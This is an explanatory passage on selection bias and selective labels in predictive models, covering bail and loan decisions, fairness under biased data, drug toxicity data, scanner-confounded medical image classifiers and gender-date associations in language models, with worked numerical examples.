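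The researchers offer two reasons to think the gains are not mainly an artifact. First, most of the improvement came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and those people's outcomes are on record. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Second, the researchers repeated the calculation under the extreme assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. The reduction in failures was still about 14%, or 58% of the original estimate, and the reduction in jailing was about 19%, or 44% of the original.

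These calculations assume that judges always follow the model, so they describe what better predictions could achieve, not what a court would gain by giving judges a score. A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan also covered 758,027 New York decisions. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the study estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The other judges may make such mistakes too.

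### Ranges and exact answers from several judges

Researchers can avoid guessing the missing outcomes by calculating the lowest and highest risks that fit the data. In the invented example, 500 of the 1,000 defendants were jailed, and 140 of those released failed. The risk for the whole group must be between 14%, if none of the jailed defendants would have failed, and 64%, if all of them would have.

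Data from several judges can narrow this range if each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, which they published in its final form in 2025, prove that the tightest possible limits are these:

- **Lower limit:** the largest share of defendants, across judges, who were released and failed.
- **Upper limit:** the smallest value, across judges, of that share plus the share jailed.

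The lower and upper limits on the default rate can come from different decision-makers. Suppose a careful loan officer approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 default. A permissive officer with 1,000 similar applicants approves 700, and 150 default. From the first officer's records, the default rate among all applicants is between 3% and 43%. From the second's, it is between 15% and 45%. Combining the two narrows the range to between 15% and 43%. D'Amour explains that combining decision-makers in this way also gives tighter limits on an algorithm's performance than the earlier practice of comparing the algorithm only with the most permissive decision-maker.

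A stronger assumption gives an exact answer. With two judges, the formula of Chen and colleagues reduces to

**risk = (difference in failures per defendant) / (difference in release rates).**

This is the failure rate among the additional people whom the more lenient judge releases. It equals the risk for everyone only if those people are typical. The table compares the judge from the first example with two possible lenient judges, each of whom sees 1,000 similar defendants.

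| | Share released: calm / agitated | Number released | Failures | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 80% / 20% | 500 | 140 | |
| Lenient judge A | 100% / 40% | 700 | 220 | 80 / 200 = 0.40 |
| Lenient judge B | 90% / 60% | 750 | 270 | 130 / 250 = 0.52 |

Judge A releases 20 percentage points more of each group, so the additional 200 people are half calm and half agitated, like the whole population. Most of the additional people judge B releases are agitated, so the formula overestimates the risk. A researcher who did not know who was agitated could not tell the two cases apart. The limits remain correct in both cases, and with judge B they are 27% and 52%.

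Chen and colleagues consider the assumption behind the exact formula too strong for many real decisions. They tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayment. They simulated ten loan officers who relied partly on a hidden factor related to repayment, then deleted the outcomes of applicants the officers rejected. Reweighting the approved loans by their recorded features did about as well as no correction, as the theory suggests when selection depends on something unrecorded. A model trained to perform well in the worst case within the limits was more accurate, and its advantage grew with the influence of the hidden factor. It was also more accurate than the exact method when that method's assumption held, probably because the exact method divides one estimate by another, which magnifies small errors. However, the simulation assigned officers at random, a condition that would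 fail at a bank that sends difficult applications to senior staff.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan and colleagues, 2022) gives more general limits for cases where an unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome.

### A randomized trial of a bail score

Researchers can also randomize whether judges see a model's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that did this in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine facts about a person's age and criminal history. The score leads to a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without it.

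The researchers could not calculate a judge's total number of errors, because nobody knows how the people who had to post cash bail would have behaved without that condition. But they could calculate how the score changed that total. Suppose that in 1,000 hearings without the score, judges release 700 people and 140 fail to appear. In 1,000 hearings with it, they release 650 and 110 fail to appear. Because hearings were randomly assigned, the same number of people in each group would fail to appear if everyone were released, apart from chance. The score therefore led judges to detain 30 more people who would have failed to appear. They detained 50 more people in total, so the other 20 would have appeared. With 30 fewer mistaken releases and 20 more unnecessary detentions, total errors fell by 10.

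The method assumes that the advice affects a defendant's behavior only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if judges told defendants their scores and this changed the defendants' behavior.

In the trial, judges agreed with the recommendation in 70% of the 943 hearings where they did not see it and 76% of the 948 where they did. Seeing it did not change their overall error rate. The score alone was worse than judges at predicting who would fail to appear or commit a new violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have done neither.

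The researchers could learn this from the first group's counts, without having the score alone decide any hearings. The score recommended cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released without it, and release without cash bail for 89 people on whom the judge imposed it. Outcomes for the 195 are on record. If fewer than 53 of them failed to appear, the score made more errors than the judge, whatever the 89 would have done without cash bail.

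These results are compatible with the New York estimates, which came from a model trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases and relied on the assumption that judges would obey it. The Wisconsin score is a simple checklist, and the judge was free to ignore it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model of the time did worse than the judge. They counted an unnecessary cash bail and a missed failure as equally bad, and a court that cared more about one of them might rank the alternatives differently. Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider evidence in *Man and machine* and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

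### Approving some cases at random, or filling in the rest

A bank can obtain the missing outcomes by approving a few applicants whom it would normally reject. If it chooses 50 of 1,000 rejected applicants at random and 15 default, it can estimate a default rate of 30% for the whole group, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 43%. The bank doesn't need a theory of how its loan officers think, but the officers must not overrule the random choice when an applicant worries them, and the bank must pay for the 15 defaults. A court could hardly justify releasing people it considered dangerous to collect the same kind of data.

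Random approvals matter more once a model makes the decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case where each version of a model determines which outcomes are available to train the next. Suppose a bank lends when the predicted default rate is below 20%. If the model predicts 5% for a group whose true rate is 25%, the bank lends, loses money and corrects the model. If it predicts 30% for a group whose true rate is 10%, the bank never lends to that group, so it never gets the repayment data that would reveal the error.

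Lenders more often use reject inference, estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. In its simplest form, a lender trains a model on approved loans, uses it to predict outcomes for the rejected applicants, and trains a second model on everyone. This adds no information about the rejected applicants, just as imputing lactate levels added none about untested patients. Another version assumes that rejected applicants are riskier, by some fixed factor, than approved applicants with the same file. In the bail example the correct factor would be about 1.9 (0.52 / 0.28), but the data on released defendants fit a factor of 1 or 3 equally well. Heckman's method, which economists use for missing wages, replaces the factor with an assumption about how the unmeasured influences are distributed. Loans that rejected applicants obtained elsewhere provide real outcomes, but only for people another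 lender approved.

Experts' decisions can supply some of the missing information. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some cases are so clear to decision-makers that they never appear in the labeled data, so weighting the labeled cases can't account for them. The paper proposes labeling a case as a bad outcome if decision-makers consistently reject cases like it. This is reasonable if they agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the model will learn it from those labels.

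*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to predicting neurological recovery. It separates patients with known outcomes from those whose recovery nobody could observe, and uses expert judgments only for the second group, to estimate what would have happened. Readers can then see how much of a model's apparent accuracy depends on those judgments.

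### Whether biased officials produce biased models

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on selective labels from prejudiced officials' decisions can favor the group those officials treated more harshly. This challenges the common assumption that such a model will inherit the officials' prejudice.

Suppose that minority and majority defendants with the same record are equally risky, and that half of each group is agitated, as in the first example. Judges treat majority defendants as before, so the model estimates their risk at 0.28. The table shows three ways judges might treat minority defendants.

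| Treatment of minority defendants | Released per 1,000 | Failures | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as majority: release 80% of calm, 20% of agitated | 500 | 140 | 0.28 |
| Higher bar: release 40% of calm, no agitated | 200 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Indifference: release 20% of each | 200 | 80 | 0.40 |

In the second row, judges demand more of minority defendants, so the few they release are especially safe. The model then rates the minority as less risky than the majority, which reverses the judges' bias. In the third row, judges are just as harsh but ignore demeanor. The model then estimates the minority's risk correctly but underestimates the majority's, so minority defendants still look riskier by comparison.

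The choice of label can also determine whether a model is biased. A model trained to predict whether a judge will jail someone will copy the harsher treatment in both the second and third rows. In medicine, developers sometimes count untested patients as healthy. If a disease is equally common in two groups but doctors test 80% of the sick people in one and 40% in the other, a model trained on those labels will predict that the second group is half as likely to be ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites research from 2022 in which unequal testing produced biased labels.

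In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018), Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou studied models that developers adjust to be fair using data that biased decisions have filtered. They proved that under certain conditions the adjusted model still harms the group that the original decisions harmed.

Suppose a bank wants to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in a majority group and a minority group. In the past it lent to every reliable majority applicant but only to the half of reliable minority applicants with the best files.

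| Reliable applicants | Number | Approved by the new model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all in the data | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Minority, in the data | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Minority, previously rejected | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Minority, all | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |

The bank's records show 80% for both groups, but the model actually approves only 55% of reliable minority applicants. Both results can be true because the first is about the risk a model assigns to people with the same file, and the second is about a fairness check on people whose files were unusually good.

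*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also warns against measuring such gaps only among people who were accepted, and proposes predicting the missing outcomes. The result is only as reliable as those predictions. Some fairness measures, such as the difference between groups' loan approval rates, avoid the problem because they do not use outcomes.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that researchers can sometimes prove that a better model exists without knowing the missing outcomes. Suppose the same share of each of two groups has a certain record. In each group, judges released 90% of the people with that record, and 20% of those released failed. The true risk is then between 18% and 28%, depending on how the jailed 10% would have behaved. If a court's current tool recommends jail for everyone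 with that record, recommending release instead would reduce errors in both groups anywhere in that range, and would leave the gap in jailing rates unchanged. This could matter in American employment law, under which a hiring procedure may be illegal if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well. The researchers have not yet applied the method to real decisions.

### Drug candidates that nobody tested

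Chemists make similar decisions when they choose which compounds to develop. In *Beyond survivorship bias*, Dunn and Beltran (2026) examine models that predict whether a potential drug will be toxic. These models are trained on compounds that got far enough to produce safety data. Chemists had already dropped many others because of a suspicious structure, an early warning sign or an expert's doubts, often without recording why. Generative AI now proposes compounds like the ones chemists dropped.

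The selection happens in stages:

proposal → synthesis → screening → further development → full safety evaluation.

A model's error is measured on the compounds that reached the end. Because of selection, its error may be higher across all the compounds chemists proposed. Its error may differ again on a generator's proposals, because the generator suggests a different mix of compounds or because the drugs will be used differently, for example at another dose. Dunn and Beltran separate these sources of error but note that measuring them requires assumptions or evidence beyond the data on surviving compounds.

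In their hypothetical example, 8% of past proposals belonged to a chemical family that can form harmful by-products in the body, but only 1% of fully evaluated compounds did. A new generator draws 15% of its proposals from this family. Someone who compared that 15% with the 1% among evaluated compounds would think the family had become 15 times as common, when its share of proposals has not quite doubled.

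Compounds in this family were about a ninth as likely as others to reach full evaluation. If the reasons were on record, researchers could give more weight to those that were fully evaluated. But weighting would understate the danger, as it would for agitated defendants, if chemists made exceptions only for compounds that looked unusually safe. If they made no exceptions, no compounds in the family would have been fully evaluated, so researchers would have none to weight.

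Chemists abandon some compounds because they are too weak, too hard to make or commercially unattractive, so a dropped compound was not necessarily toxic. Dunn and Beltran therefore recommend tracing why each kind of compound was dropped before deciding how far to trust a model's predictions about it. They also ask whether the old rule protected patients, since a company that removes it may lose a safeguard that the model does not replace. Their paper proposes a procedure and does not measure the error in any existing model.

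Unlike courts, drug companies can test some of the rejected cases without endangering anyone. Dunn and Beltran describe a study of 51 compounds that a company had dropped because of liver toxicity. Researchers tested them on a liver cell line and on small samples of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. At least one test flagged 38 of the compounds as toxic, and both missed the other 13. Such tests can fill part of the gap in the data, but a model trained on their results would also wrongly learn that some of the 13 were safe.

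## Image classifiers and language models trained on filtered data

Models for bail, credit and drug safety mostly use inputs that people have chosen and named. An image classifier uses raw pixels, which can carry information nobody meant to include, such as which machine took a scan. If a filter on the training data links the machine to the disease, the classifier can learn to recognize the machine.

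Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend first asking whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Their test is to imagine editing the image. If a dermatologist calls a mole "suspicious" from a photograph, editing the photograph could change that label, so the image causes the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, because the disease determines both the result and the mole's appearance. Predicting the biopsy result from the photograph is therefore an anti-causal task, in which the model infers a cause from its effect.

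Castro and colleagues then ask, as Zadrozny did, whether selection depended on the input, the outcome or both. Selection on the image alone leaves the disease risk for each image correct. Selection on the disease alone makes the disease too common or too rare in the dataset, as in a case-control study, but developers can correct for that if they know the disease's true frequency. Selection on both, or on causes of both, can create false associations.

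### A scanner that predicts disease

Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 patients have a lung disease, and half of the sick and half of the healthy patients were scanned on each of two machines, A and B. On either machine, a shadow appears in 80% of sick patients' images and 20% of healthy patients' images. Each machine also leaves a faint mark. A research team keeps 90% of the sick patients from scanner A and 90% of the healthy patients from scanner B, but only 10% of the other two groups. The diagram is

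shadow ← disease → S ← scanner → mark.

| Image | Sick / healthy in the dataset | Risk in the dataset | Risk among all 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A, shadow | 360 / 10 | 97% | 80% |
| Scanner A, no shadow | 90 / 40 | 69% | 20% |
| Scanner B, shadow | 40 / 90 | 31% | 80% |
| Scanner B, no shadow | 10 / 360 | 3% | 20% |

In the dataset, a patient with a clear image from scanner A is more likely to have the disease than a patient with a shadow on an image from scanner B. The most accurate yes-or-no rule is to diagnose everyone scanned on A and no one scanned on B, regardless of shadows, but this rule is accurate only because of how the data were filtered.

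| Test images | Accuracy of the scanner rule | Accuracy of the shadow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same filter as the training data | 90% | 80% |
| No filter | 50% | 80% |
| Opposite filter, favoring sick patients from B and healthy ones from A | 10% | 80% |

As with the bail data, a test on cases held back from the same dataset would favor the wrong rule.

A team that knew how its own filter selected images could use inverse probability weighting, although the 1,000 images would provide only as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. Someone who downloaded the dataset might not know the percentages, but if the files record which scanner took each image, they could instead require that predictions be unrelated to the scanner among patients with the same disease status.

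The shadow rule meets this condition, because it flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones on each scanner. The filter changed how many sick patients came from each scanner, but not what a sick patient's image from a given scanner looks like. A rule that flags the same share of sick patients on both scanners will therefore flag that share under any such filter. The chance that a flagged patient is sick still depends on how common the disease is.

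### When the right condition depends on the diagram

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that this condition does not suit every task. They want predictions that would not change if an irrelevant attribute, such as the scanner, had been different. Since nobody can observe the same image with both values of the attribute, they derive conditions that such a model must meet in ordinary data.

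| Task | Why the label and the attribute are associated | Predictions must be unrelated to the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes the image or text | Common cause or selection | Among cases with the same label |
| Image or text causes the label | Common cause | Overall |
| Image or text causes the label | Selection | Among cases with the same label |

The last row also assumes that the parts of the input affected by the attribute tell us nothing more about the label.

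The table follows from d-separation. In the scanner example, the path from shadow to scanner runs through the disease, so conditioning on the disease blocks it. It would also block the path if disease and scanner had a common cause, for instance if one hospital had both sicker patients and scanner A.

Now suppose a model predicts from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful, and its predictions should not depend on whether the tone is positive. A sensible model might look at how detailed the review is. If book reviews tend to be more positive and book buyers vote more generously, the diagram is

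detail → helpful votes ← book → positive tone.

Here the label, helpful votes, is a collider. Detail and tone are unrelated overall but become related among reviews with the same votes. The condition from the scanner example would therefore penalize a good model. If selection had linked votes and tone instead, the path would be detail → helpful votes → S ← positive tone, and conditioning on votes would block that path.

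Imposing the wrong condition can do harm. In the filtered scans, the shadow rule flags 74% of the images from scanner A and 26% of those from scanner B, because most of the sick patients were scanned on A. A developer who required the model to flag equal shares from both scanners would push it to overlook shadows in images from A or to flag clear images from B. Two patients with identical lungs could then get different results because they were scanned on different machines.

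Veitch and colleagues found a similar effect in Amazon reviews. They trained BERT, a language model, to predict whether a product had the tag "Clothing", an anti-causal task because the product shapes what people write. They selected the reviews so that the tag was associated with the star rating, then tested the model by swapping positive and negative adjectives. Penalizing dependence on the rating among reviews with the same tag made the predictions change less when adjectives were swapped, whereas penalizing overall dependence made them change more than with no penalty.

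The wrong condition is not always so harmful. In another test, the researchers altered the words "the" and "a" to create an irrelevant signal. Changing that signal reversed 1.4% of predictions with the right penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the wrong penalty. The right condition is necessary but not sufficient for predictions to be unaffected by an irrelevant signal, since a model can satisfy it on average and still change its prediction for individual cases.

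### One penalty for several kinds of bias

Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, argue that the source of the bias is largely irrelevant when the task is anti-causal. Their Standard Anti-Causal Model contains the path disease → image → prediction and two groups of variables that can mislead the classifier. One group lies on non-causal paths between disease and image, opened by a common cause or by selection. The other consists of mediators, which the disease affects and which affect the image. For example, doctors may fit sick patients with a chest drain that shows up on the scan, and a classifier that relies on the drain will miss sick patients who have not yet been treated.

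They prove that all these misleading effects disappear if predictions are independent of the whole set of bias attributes among cases with the same label. The proof requires that the label cause the image, that the recorded attributes cover every misleading path, and that every label occur with every value of the attributes. If the research team had kept only sick patients from scanner A and healthy ones from scanner B, the scanner rule would satisfy the independence condition, because all patients with the same label would come from the same scanner.

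To impose the condition, DISCO trains a neural network to minimize

**prediction error + λ × dCor²(prediction, attributes | label),**

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and dCor is the distance correlation. For each pair of images k and l with the same label, let a be the difference between their predictions and b the difference between their attributes. Subtract each image's average difference from a, add back the average over all pairs, and call the result Aₖₗ. Do the same with b to get Bₖₗ. The squared distance correlation for that label is

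**Σ AₖₗBₖₗ / √(Σ Aₖₗ² × Σ Bₖₗ²),**

and the penalty averages this over the labels. Suppose four sick patients include two from each scanner. If the model gives both patients from A a risk of 0.9 and both from B a risk of 0.5, the distance correlation is 1. If it gives one patient from each scanner 0.9 and the other 0.5, it is 0. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also detects curved relationships, such as high predictions for both the youngest and the oldest patients. When the label is a continuous measurement, the method gives more weight to images with similar labels.

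The exact calculation normally needs memory proportional to the cube of the number of images in a training batch. One version of DISCO avoids this by sampling reference images, and the other rearranges the algebra so that memory use grows only with the square of that number. The network uses the attributes during training but needs only the image to make a prediction.

Kavak and colleagues tested both versions of DISCO against seven other methods. For each dataset, the table shows the scores of the better DISCO version and the best other method. Higher scores are better and 1 is perfect, but the measures differ between datasets.

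| Dataset and task | Source of the bias | No correction | DISCO | Best other method | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaleB: direction a face is turned | Selection by lighting | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| FairFace: labeled sex | Selection by skin tone | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| dSprites: position of a shape | Common cause | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Blob: brightness of a spot | Mediator | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
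| Waterbirds: type of bird | Mediator | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MNLI: relation between two sentences | Negation words | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Not available |

The first two rows show how much accuracy fell when the training data was filtered. For FairFace, the researchers chose a pairing of sex and skin tone, then kept each matching photograph with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1, as in the scanner example. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.74, and DISCO recovered nearly three quarters of the loss. For the YaleB faces, where the filter was stricter, it recovered about half.

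The results support the claim that one penalty can reduce bias from several sources. They are weaker evidence that DISCO is better than the other methods, because its lead is small on three of the five datasets where it comes first. None of the datasets is medical. The researchers chose the settings for every method using unbiased validation data, except on MNLI, where none existed. The tests therefore relied on a form of external data that the theory does not mention and that a hospital with only filtered scans would not have.

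In another test, the network predicted the size of a shape whose horizontal and vertical positions were misleading. A version given information about only one of these positions became less sensitive to both, but some of the bias remained.

### Whether the two positions conflict

Veitch et al. and Kavak et al. largely agree on anti-causal tasks. Both require independence among cases with the same label, whether a common cause or selection produced the association. A developer who knows that the disease causes the image therefore does not need to know which of these linked the disease to the scanner. The agreement does not extend to causal tasks. A classifier trained on dermatologists' visual judgments might need a different condition from one trained on biopsy results, even if both use the same photographs.

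Researchers disagree more fundamentally about which associations to remove. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways groups of patients can differ in a dataset. A disease may be more common in one group, look different on that group's scans, or be labeled by different standards. Any of these differences can be real or come from how people assembled the data, and no one can tell which from the data alone.

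Jones and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. In the first, a dataset shows more skin cancer in some racial groups than in others because access to a dermatology clinic determined who entered it. In the second, Alzheimer's disease is more common among older patients because age raises the risk. They would remove the first association and keep the second. Kavak and colleagues, by contrast, give age as an example of a confounder to deal with when predicting Alzheimer's.

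Suppose Alzheimer's disease affects 5% of patients aged 65 and 30% of those aged 85. At both ages, a brain region has shrunk in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. A patient with shrinkage then has a 17% risk of having the disease at 65 and a 63% risk at 85. In a dataset with equal numbers of each age, a model that uses only shrinkage satisfies DISCO's condition and gives both patients a risk of 46%. This figure is useful if the model is supposed to measure what the scan shows, but it misstates both patients' risk. A hospital that knew the disease's prevalence at each age could combine it with the scan result using Bayes' rule.

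DISCO's users can leave an attribute such as age out of the penalty so that the model can still use it. But they need to know whether the association will persist where doctors use the model. Jones and colleagues suggest asking the same question to separate fair from unfair associations.

Some filters also fall outside DISCO's conditions. Suppose curators discard blurry scans but make exceptions for patients with a rare disease. The path image → S ← disease then contains no other variable that the penalty could use. Castro and colleagues note that recovery is difficult in such cases without assumptions about exactly how selection worked. Differences in how a disease looks can be just as hard to correct. If doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors in another, the disease will look more advanced in the first region's scans. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear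 whether any general method can correct this without better data.

### Gender and dates in language models

Filters can also affect the text that language models learn from. About as many girls as boys were born in 1801, but far fewer women than men of that generation have a Wikipedia biography. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, proposed that this could teach a model to associate gender with dates. The diagram is

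birth year → access to resources ← gender,

with an arrow from access to resources to S, because people with more resources are more likely to become well known. As in the example of the heart disease drug, selection on a consequence of a collider opens the path.

To test the idea, McMilin gave models sentences such as "In 1953, he was a teenager" with the pronoun hidden, and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to male and female words. The sentences described a person only by age, and McMilin left out old age because women outlive men in many places. McMilin varied the year, the country or the name of a Reddit forum. The table shows how closely the probability of female words followed each ordering.

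| What the sentence mentioned | Correlation, BERT large | Correlation, RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|
| Year, from 1801 to 2011 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Country, from the lowest to the highest ranked for gender equality | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Reddit forum, from the smallest to the largest share of female commenters | 0.05 | 0.34 |

These correlations measure how steady the trends are, not how large. The last row comes closest to testing the explanation. RoBERTa's training data included web pages shared on Reddit, and BERT's did not, so only RoBERTa should have picked up the forums' gender imbalance. But the two models differ in other ways, and some forum names are not gender-neutral. The trend over time could also arise because older writing often used "he" for people in general, which could affect a model even if its sources covered men and women equally.

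*Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) applies the recoverability theorem to this problem. A sentence with no clues about gender does not separate the pronoun from selection, so training on more text from the same sources would not remove the association. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa showed no clear improvement over smaller ones.

The 2024 version of McMilin (2022), *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, has the most extensive measurements, covering models from BERT to GPT-4 Turbo Preview, tested in February 2024. The associations with dates and countries appeared across a range of models. A thousandfold difference in model size had relatively little effect on the strength of these associations. Later training stages, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and respond to human ratings, seemed to matter more.

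McMilin also used the association to detect whether a sentence leaves gender open. Adding an early or a late date should change the predicted pronoun only if it does. In "The doctor told the man that he would be at risk without the vaccination", the pronoun refers to the man, and changing the date shifted the pronoun probabilities by at most 0.3 percentage points in six models. When "the patient" replaced "the man", the shift was between 6 and 27 points. Across a standard set of such sentences, a cutoff of half a point separated those that leave gender open from those that specify it with a balanced accuracy of about 84% for RoBERTa large, about 85% for one version of GPT-3.5, and 62% for GPT-4. Guessing would score 50%.

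A limited search found no repeat of the date and country tests on models released in 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. Related work measures other associations. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested six older models on 62 kinds of place and found significant gender associations in all six. But men and women may actually use some of those places at different rates, so the results do not isolate the effect of selection.

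*Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares two types of language model trained on the same openly available text. Models that fill in hidden words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than models that predict the next word. Text selection cannot explain this difference, because the training data was the same. A gender association in a model may therefore come from the training method, the filter, or both.

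### Why the diagram is hard to draw

A causal diagram for a hospital study has variables such as age and diagnosis. Pixels work poorly as variables because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel without changing anything about the patient. Words have a similar problem, since a writer can express enthusiasm in many ways and the same word can mean different things. Veitch and colleagues divide a text into parts according to whether each part affects the label and whether the irrelevant attribute affects it, instead of listing every feature. This division is enough to derive their conditions, but it does not identify which words belong to which part.

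*A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) suggests that images may not contain enough information to identify causal links without medical knowledge. Castro and colleagues recommend collecting details of how patients were chosen, which machines took the images and how people produced the labels, then using those details to draw the causal diagram. The arrow between image and label can still be uncertain. If the labels come from radiologists' reports, the image may have caused them, but the radiologist may also have seen a blood test that settled the diagnosis.

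Text from the web passes through many filters. For a person to appear in RoBERTa's training data through Reddit, someone had to write about them, and someone else had to share the page in a post that received at least three upvotes. Each step could depend on gender, date and country, among other things. McMilin had to draw the diagram from intuition and general knowledge, because datasets do not usually come with a description of how people and events got into them.

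A penalty like DISCO's is also hard to apply to general language training. It requires a defined label and a record of the misleading attributes for every example, but a language model learns to predict almost any word from the words around it. Developers could apply the penalty to a narrower task, such as classifying reviews, if they knew which attributes to record.
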